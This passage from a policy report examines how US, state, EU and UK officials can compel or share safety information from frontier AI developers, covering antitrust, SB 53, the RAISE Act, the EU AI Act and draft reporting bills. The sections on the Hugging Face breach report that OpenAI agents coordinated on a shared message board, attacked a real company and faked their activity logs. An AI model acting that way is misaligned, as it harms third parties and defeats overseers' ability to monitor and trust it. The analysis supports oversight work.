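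The administration was unsympathetic to the request. According to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, much more than Amodei's essay requested. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

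In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety should get special protection. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, including faster business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies should weigh safety against lost competition at all.

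The experts are right about most exchanges of information, where a clear statement and a quick reply would remove much of the uncertainty. Antitrust lawyer Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that developers have more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests, and OpenAI's weeks of work with its rivals support this. Guidance would help less with an agreed slowdown, since a private plaintiff could still sue.

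Fear of antitrust law is also only one obstacle to sharing. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. Members have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so legal worries probably explain their silence in this case. They have much less reason to tell competitors about an embarrassing incident, and an antitrust waiver would not change that.

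### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption in July 2026, before Amodei's essay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect exchanges about six kinds of AI security risk, including help with biological weapons and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. It would also fill the largest gap in the 2015 Act by covering models that substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or shut them down, including by deception.

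To qualify for the protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct had another purpose. It would also need internal controls on what it did with a rival's information. Developers could even agree to delay a model if they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need the department's approval, but the department could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

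Just Security's article, whose writers advised the bill's sponsors, calls abuse "highly unlikely". The risk may be greater than that. A developer nearly always gains something commercially when its rivals delay a model, so courts would have to decide how much gain is insubstantial. The bill's list of forbidden exchanges also omits "future competitive planning", which the 2015 Act's list includes. The omission makes sense if companies are to agree on a delay, but it would also make it easier for them to present discussions of release plans as safety discussions.

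Another flaw in the bill is that developers could exchange reports about a dangerous model without telling any government agency. The Justice Department would receive notice when developers agreed to a delay, but could use it only to seek an injunction. Its lawyers might therefore learn that three companies had stopped work on a model but be unable to tell CAISI why. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to send CAISI a copy of the notice, with the same protection from FOIA. It could also require a short summary of any serious risk the companies discuss.

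### Five exchanges, from low risk to high

| What developers share | Main antitrust concern | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a cyberattack or software flaw | Very little while the 2015 Act is in force | Leave out product plans |
| Methods for testing models and building safeguards | A shared standard could exclude smaller rivals | Publish the methods or let others join |
| Recent incidents and near misses | Reports may reveal unreleased products | Have an outside body remove names and launch plans |
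| Current scores of named, unreleased models | Rivals learn how strong the next product is | Send scores to CAISI and return only broad findings |
| Training plans and release dates, or an agreement to delay | Courts may treat an agreed delay as illegal per se | Use section 708, or have Congress require the delay |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Testing unreleased models would be closer to the fourth row. The investment firm a16z (2026) wants regulators to remain highly suspicious when competitors share future prices, output or innovation plans, which would include a list of upcoming training runs.

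The legal risk of a pause also depends on how developers arrange it. If each decides for itself to stop when a model fails a test, there is no agreement to challenge. It is riskier for each company to contract separately with the same auditor, who can order a pause, because one company's failed test can then stop another's work. A direct promise between the companies is the riskiest. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove an illegal agreement.

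The official with twenty questions can avoid most of these problems by acting as the go-between. Each developer would answer BIS separately, and CAISI would compare the answers and tell all six developers what to look for, without sharing names or scores. Trade secret law and section 705 of the DPA would still limit what CAISI could pass on. Asking the Frontier Model Forum to collect the answers would leave out SpaceXAI, which is not a member, and would not avoid the PRA, because the rules also cover questions that an agency has someone else ask on its behalf.

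If CAISI found that two developers had seen the same alarming behaviour, their engineers would need to talk directly. They could rely on the 2015 Act until 11 December to discuss a break-in or an escape from a test environment. For anything else, the official should ask the Justice Department to review a narrow plan within days, and should start work on a section 708 agreement in case the developers later need to delay a model together.

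## Obtaining information under California, New York, EU and UK law

To compel answers, the federal official has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as defence production. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws specifically about frontier models. The United Kingdom hasn't, but its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Officials in these places could get answers to some of the twenty questions without going through OIRA, and in some cases could share the answers with the US federal government.

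### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the 2023 federal order used. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

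The law makes developers disclose four things:

- a framework explaining how a large developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks, which the company must publish and follow;
- a public report on each new frontier model, due by the time the company releases it;
- a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) on any "critical safety incident";
- a confidential summary for Cal OES of any assessment a large developer makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

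A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell law enforcement or another suitable authority. The report can be very short. According to the text of the code on Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

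#### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadlines. Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition to the July 2026 breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

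Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet the condition about testing, since OpenAI had been measuring hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The condition about catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet, because SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and this incident caused far less harm.

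California officials reached the same conclusion. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation they had conducted with OpenAI's permission. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board, that 700 had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

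The faked logs make the deception condition much easier to satisfy. Cal OES gave its opinion before that evidence was public. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that a company does not have to report an incident until it has established that the incident was deceptive and dangerous, even though the purpose of reporting is to find that out.

OpenAI also limited the outside investigation. The researchers could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards had been. A state with its own investigative powers would not have to accept such terms.

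#### Summaries of internal use

The confidential summaries are closer to what the official wants because they cover models that may never have been released to the public. A developer must submit them every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to the state, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

If a developer finished an alarming assessment in early October, Cal OES might not receive the summary until January. Cal OES might also learn little from the summary, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment" without setting a minimum standard for the assessment. A company that tests its internal models carefully will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't. Arnold and Llerena warn that reporting duties of this kind can reward companies for skipping risk assessments or doing them less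 rigorously.

#### Enforcement so far

A developer that violates SB 53 can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. That is a hundred times the maximum fine for ignoring a DPA survey, but SB 53 doesn't include prison terms for executives.

Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation. In February 2026 it claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this. They disagreed about how to interpret the framework, which OpenAI had written, and a company can make such accusations harder to prove by writing a vaguer framework.

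In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Cal OES must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year, starting in 2027. An official account of what it has received should therefore appear soon, and even a count of zero would be informative because there are so few developers.

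California has obtained more through older powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the nuisance claim. Deception and public nuisance are general legal claims, so the state can pursue them whether or not the breach met SB 53's definition.

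#### Sending the twenty questions from Sacramento

Cal OES could not send the twenty questions under SB 53, because the law specifies what developers must report and gives the office no power to write its own questionnaire. The attorney general could send them under California's Government Code, which lets the heads of state departments issue subpoenas and written questions when they investigate matters within their responsibility. A court can enforce both. The attorney general would set the deadline, which could be 30 days. But each company would know that the attorney general might oppose it in court, and the attorney general and OpenAI are already opponents in court.

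Reports filed under SB 53 are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and Cal OES must leave trade secrets and security-sensitive details out of its yearly report. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Cal OES and the attorney general may share an incident report with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. A BIS official could therefore ask California for every incident report it holds, without conducting a survey.

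The summaries of internal use would be more informative to BIS but are harder to share, because Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find it "confusing" that some states limit sharing of these assessments, since the federal government would lead the response to any national security threat they revealed.

#### What California may add

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. So far California has relied more on trust than on checks, but recommendations the state published in November would change this. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists broader incident reporting,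 compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

Independent testing during training would give the state information that SB 53 leaves almost entirely to the company. But most of the recommendations need new legislation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that OpenAI, which opposed an earlier, stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, now wants the state to toughen SB 53.

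### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

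Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours from identifying an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report or makes a false statement.

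New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) will supervise AI laboratories. Banks and insurers already notify it of cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so its staff have experience with urgent reports from reluctant companies, but it will need to hire people who understand model evaluations.

The shorter, 72-hour deadline helps only if an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's definition is identical to California's, and so is the one in Illinois's SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena. If another Hugging Face breach happened in January, a developer could still tell DFS that it had nothing to report.

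New York may be able to fix this more easily than California can. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the Act gives rulemaking power to a new office within DFS. The office could use a rule to specify what a useful report must contain or when a model's behaviour counts as deceptive. But it could not remove a condition the legislature wrote into the definition, so a break-in that did not increase catastrophic risk would still fall outside that definition.

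In December 2026, a New York official could not use the Act to get answers to any of the twenty questions. Even in January 2027, the official would receive incident reports and, as in California, summaries of risk from internal use, but not a full set of comparable test results. New York's general public records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. This injury test resembles the one the Supreme Court removed from federal law in *Argus Leader*, so information that the Act does not specifically protect may be slightly easier to obtain from New York agencies than from federal ones.

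### Whether Washington will override the states

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to preempt, or displace, state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps.

- In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
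- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a state law such as Colorado's AI Act would give way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

None of these repealed SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the FTC has the power to repeal them. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and an agency's policy statement does not bind courts. The administration could still win a lawsuit by persuading a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. A state could also change its law before any ruling, as Colorado did in May when it rewrote its AI Act while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided.

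Congress could override the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act whose preemption would last three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A Q&A from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, among the laws the draft would preempt. That would have given xAI the relief from AB 2013 that it is seeking from the Ninth Circuit.

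They followed it with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those three subjects cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. The bill would leave laws of general application in place, so California could still use its subpoena powers and its law on deceptive claims.

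The federal official might benefit from the loss. Under the bill as introduced, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would receive incident reports, according to a July summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Commerce would no longer have to ask California for copies. But the states would have less reason to employ people who understand these reports, and the country would depend on one agency whose leadership changes with the presidency.

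The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. Democrats will then control the House, and Trahan published an outline on 19 November that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. It may be hard to tell which state laws are more protective. For example, if a federal law required reports of many kinds of incident within ten days, New York's duty to report a few kinds within three would have a stricter deadline but cover fewer incidents.

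SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting standard as sufficient, in which case a developer that meets that standard does not have to report separately to the state, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers than either state has. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that figure or of learning that it will, so the AI Office may hear about a training run before it finishes.

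If the AI Office wants to know more, it can proceed as follows.

1. It may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, an informal stage at which the two sides can discuss what the office needs.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
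3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts and require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses a request, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or denies access to a model. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

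A penalty of 3 per cent of turnover would be €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, far more than any American penalty for withholding test results. CAISI's voluntary agreements also have no equivalent to Article 92.

#### What changed in August 2026

Developers' duties under these parts of the Act began on 2 August 2025, as did the confidentiality rules in Article 78. The powers in Articles 91 and 92, and the fines in Article 101, took effect a year later. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

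In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for these powers. In late July, Arnold and Llerena still expected enforcement to start soon.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the AI Office has used its new powers. The Act does not require the Office to announce requests for information, and the answers would be confidential. A company would also have a strong incentive to settle the matter during the structured dialogue, before the Commission sends a formal demand.

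#### Reports promised under the Code of Practice

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

Signatories promise to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. The model report covers the risks the company identified, how it tested for them and why it considers them acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later.

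The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The Code is far more useful than SB 53 for an event like the Hugging Face breach, because its cybersecurity category applies even if nobody is hurt. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also been publicly released by then, which makes it harder to argue that the whole event was private research.

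#### The twenty questions in Brussels

The AI Office could ask the six developers for the results of hacking tests on any model they sell in the EU, and could set a 30-day deadline. The companies could not object, as they might under the DPA, that the law was written for something else.

Developers would have a better objection to questions about unreleased models, because Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company that uses a model only in its California offices could argue that the Commission has no authority to ask about it. The Commission could answer that developers must assess risks throughout a model's life, and that the duty to notify the Commission can arise during training. The Commission's argument is strongest for a model the company plans to launch in Europe, and weak for one it intends to keep for its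 own researchers.

EU law also distinguishes between facts and admissions. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission could make a chemical company answer factual questions but not admit to breaking the law. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, demanding test scores would be allowed, but asking "Why did you fail to assess this risk adequately?" would not.

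Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, to request only what is strictly necessary, and to delete information it no longer needs. Members of the public can request EU documents under a 2001 regulation, which protects companies' commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such public-interest exception, so a developer's secrets are in principle slightly more likely to be disclosed under EU law, at least if a court thinks the danger to the public is serious enough.

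An American official might also be able to see the answers. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5), which allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries that have agreed to protect it. That term describes BIS better than CAISI, which is not a regulator. The US would first need to negotiate an agreement, and the Commission might ask for American test results in return.

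### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Companies give it early access to models, sometimes with safeguards removed, and discuss the test results with its staff. The arrangement goes back to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. Later understandings, such as the one the government signed with OpenAI in July 2025, are voluntary and not legally binding.

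The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, a document or an answer, so any of the six developers could ignore its twenty questions without penalty. Arnold and Llerena describe it as a possible source of trusted expertise for American officials. Companies cooperate mainly because that expertise gives them a skilled second opinion before a launch. This is likely to appeal less to a company that already suspects the opinion will be unfavorable.

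Other British regulators can compel answers on their own subjects. The Information Commissioner can require a company to explain how it uses personal data, Ofcom can demand information about safety on the online services it regulates, and the Competition and Markets Authority can question companies during a market investigation. None of them is well placed to ask whether an unreleased model can help make a biological weapon. Much like the United States, Britain has several powers to compel information, but none designed to obtain this kind of information from AI developers.

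In July 2024 the UK government promised legislation to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the start of 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill in the House of Lords in March 2025 to create an AI Authority, though such bills rarely pass without government support. The bill would make companies give the authority records of the third-party data they train on and let accredited auditors examine their processes, but it does not specifically require companies to hand over the results of dangerous-capability tests.

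Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers information the institute holds. Officials can refuse to release a trade secret or commercially damaging information, but must weigh the public interest in disclosure. Information a company gave in confidence has firmer protection. The institute could be the American official's quickest foreign source, because it may already have tested the model in question, but it would normally want the developer's consent before sharing a result.

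### How the four compare

| | California | New York | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties August 2025; enforcement powers August 2026 | No AI statute |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office | AI Security Institute, by agreement |
| Can officials send their own questions? | Attorney general only, in an investigation | The Act mainly prescribes set reports | Yes, to check compliance | Yes, but companies need not answer |
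| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | None |
| Unreleased models | Summaries of internal risk assessments | Summaries of internal risk assessments | Disputed before a model goes on the market | Whatever the company offers |
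| Secrecy | Reports exempt from public records law | Trade secrets and competitively harmful information protected | Article 78, with a public interest exception for document requests | Exemptions, some with a public interest test |

The Paperwork Reduction Act binds only US federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to California, New York, the EU or the UK. That alone could save most of a year on the twenty questions.

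The California, New York and EU laws also avoid much of the dispute about legal authority. A developer can dispute whether an incident meets California's definition, but not whether the legislature meant to cover AI. Unlike section 705 of the DPA, these laws do not expire every few months, although Congress could override the state laws.

States face the same constitutional limits as the federal government, and developers could bring the same First Amendment and takings claims against SB 53 or the RAISE Act that xAI has brought against AB 2013. The European Commission and the British government face neither kind of claim, though EU courts can strike down disproportionate demands.

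No regime gives officials dependable access to what developers know about their unreleased models. California and New York rely on the company's own assessments, it is uncertain how the EU Act applies before a model reaches the market, and the British institute needs an invitation from the developer. Each jurisdiction also needs staff who can judge technical answers. The EU has the strongest powers on paper, including fines of 3 per cent of turnover, but these don't help officials who don't know which model to ask about.

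## Drafting a statute that requires reporting

An official who wants information from AI developers currently has to work through laws about defence production, paperwork and public records. Congress could replace most of that work with one statute requiring frontier developers to report. The statute would have to specify who reports, what triggers a report and when it is due, and address Paperwork Reduction Act clearance, secrecy, legal privilege, sharing between agencies, use in enforcement, antitrust and publication. Existing federal law offers precedents for nearly every clause, although some of them have worked badly.

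Two House bills come closest to such a statute. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 25 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. He wanted the government to have "the information needed to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9477, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee with no other sponsor. Obernolte and Trahan's broader FRONTIER Act followed four weeks later, with three sponsors from each party.

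### Who reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 shows how a reporting law can stall. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But Congress wrote the law so that this duty would not take effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had finished a regulation defining who had to report. CISA's 2024 proposal covered about 316,000 organisations, and many of them objected that it was too broad. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

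Moran's bill has the same weakness. Commerce would have 180 days to designate the models and developers the bill covers, and nobody would have to report until it did. The FRONTIER Act defines who is covered in the statute itself: anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce would still have up to 180 days to set up a reporting channel, but a dispute over coverage could not delay the whole law.

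The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise its computing threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a capable model. The bill also requires summaries of internal use only from "large" developers, which must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would not meet the revenue test, even though all its models would be unreleased. A test based on spending alone would include it.

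### What triggers a report, and how soon

Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain other events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. The list works because the operator doesn't have to decide whether a fire increased the risk of catastrophe before reporting it.

The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. Its definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's, but it includes any loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the definition's four triggers require no harm. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

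Moran's list is longer. A developer would have to report

- a model that tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get unauthorised access;
- theft of model weights, or an attempt that had a credible chance of success;
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious security implications;
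- a near miss in which only luck prevented serious harm.

The first item excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, unless the behaviour suggests that the model would do the same in ordinary use. This exception, like the similar one in California's law, would probably not have excused OpenAI from reporting the Hugging Face breach.

The third item is harder to apply. Whether a capability "could materially enable" an attack is a matter of opinion, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *NetChoice* makes it legally risky to compel opinions. Congress could instead require a report when a model crosses a risk threshold in the developer's own safety policy, or reaches a set score on a test Commerce names.

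The bank regulators' rule is a better model for the deadline than the 2022 Act. Since May 2022, banks have had to tell their federal regulator about serious computer incidents within 36 hours, and an e-mail or telephone call is enough. A company can meet a short deadline if the first notice can be incomplete. Both AI bills allow for this, since Moran's requires follow-up reports and the FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports.

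When the deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. Moran's bill would give a developer seven days after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has happened. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer 72 hours (down from 15 days in the June draft) after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". The FRONTIER Act's wording is stricter because the 72 hours can start before anyone at the company realizes that a reportable event has happened. Officials could argue, for example, that they started with the warning signs OpenAI missed before the breach.

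Neither bill would get the twenty questions answered. Reports about events arrive one at a time, and they don't let an official compare six companies' test results. A statute could add a short clause for this:

> A frontier developer shall answer, within 30 days, written questions from the Secretary about tests the developer has completed on any model, released or not. The Secretary may send the same questions to any number of developers. No penalty accrues while a court considers a developer's objection.

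The last sentence would provide the prior review that *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* requires.

### Clearance, secrecy and privilege

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 exempts the reporting requirements of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The exemption has not made the process quick, because CISA still had to propose a regulation, take comments and answer them. An AI statute therefore needs both the exemption and reporting duties that take effect without a regulation.

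Neither House bill includes an exemption from the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA). A developer could not use the PRA to avoid the FRONTIER Act's basic incident report, since the duty to report would come from the statute itself. But Commerce would probably need approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for a standard form, and again whenever it wanted to add a question. An exemption should cover both this approval requirement and the PRA's defence for people who ignore requests that OIRA has not approved, a defence the 2022 Act does not mention.

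#### The right words for Exemption 3

A statute enacted since 2009 can keep records from FOIA requesters under Exemption 3 only if it specifically cites the FOIA paragraph containing that exemption. The 2022 Act and Moran's bill both cite it, and the bill also overrides state public records laws.

The FRONTIER Act's secrecy clause could fail this test. It exempts material from disclosure "under section 552 of title 5", which is all of FOIA, without citing the paragraph. It also protects only the assessments that independent auditors prepare. Only Exemption 4, which is easier to contest, would protect incident reports and summaries of internal use. The sponsors could fix both problems by adding one sentence to the bill's reporting provisions.

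#### Privilege

In 2006 Congress passed a law that lets a bank give a privileged document to its regulator in the course of supervision and still withhold it from people who sue the bank. Most courts refuse to allow other companies this kind of selective waiver.

That law also shows that a list of covered regulators can leave one out. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the agency to the list, and banks' lawyers worried about sending the bureau privileged documents until Congress corrected the omission in December 2012. Moran's bill avoids this problem because it preserves privilege and trade secret protection for anything a developer submits under it, and its protections still apply when the information goes to other agencies. The FRONTIER Act has no privilege clause.

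### Who may use a report

Under the 2022 Act, a federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours, and CISA must distribute reports to the relevant agencies within 24 hours. Moran's bill provides only that Commerce "may" share reports with other agencies. A deadline would be better for incidents, because without one an official could neglect to share a report.

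The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to restrict reports to staff who need to know. It would let any state attorney general opt in to receive them, but it does not mention sharing them with other federal agencies. Commerce could probably still show a report to the NSA, but the bill should explicitly allow this. Both bills should also authorise warnings to organisations at risk, such as hospitals, so that officials don't have to search for authority under the Trade Secrets Act during an emergency.

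#### Limits on enforcement

Aviation has the best-tested limits. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned the pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots hesitated to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The programme has since received more than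 two million reports.

Moran's bill would give developers similar protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no government could use it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The bill makes exceptions for preventing a risk to national security or public safety, and for enforcing the reporting duty. Anyone could still sue over the incident using evidence from other sources.

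The first exception is so wide that Commerce could have relied on it for the export controls of June 2026. The rule on evidence may be too strict. Prosecutors who charged a company with lying in a report would need to show the report to a jury, and the exception for enforcing the reporting duty might not cover lying, which is a separate crime.

The FRONTIER Act does not limit how recipients can use incident reports. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, could opt in to receive the company's reports. OpenAI's lawyers would then draft every report with that lawsuit in mind.

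#### Antitrust and publication

Neither bill protects developers that discuss their reports with one another. Congress could attach the Schiff–Banks exemption, which Representative Latta introduced in the House as H.R. 9914 with eight co-sponsors, including Moran, Obernolte and Trahan.

NASA's aviation programme is again a good model for publication, with a monthly bulletin and a searchable database of anonymous reports. Bank examination shows the harm of not publishing. Examiners' findings are so secret that a bank generally may not reveal its own rating. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors were slow to act on what they knew, and depositors could not press them to hurry because they didn't know about the warnings.

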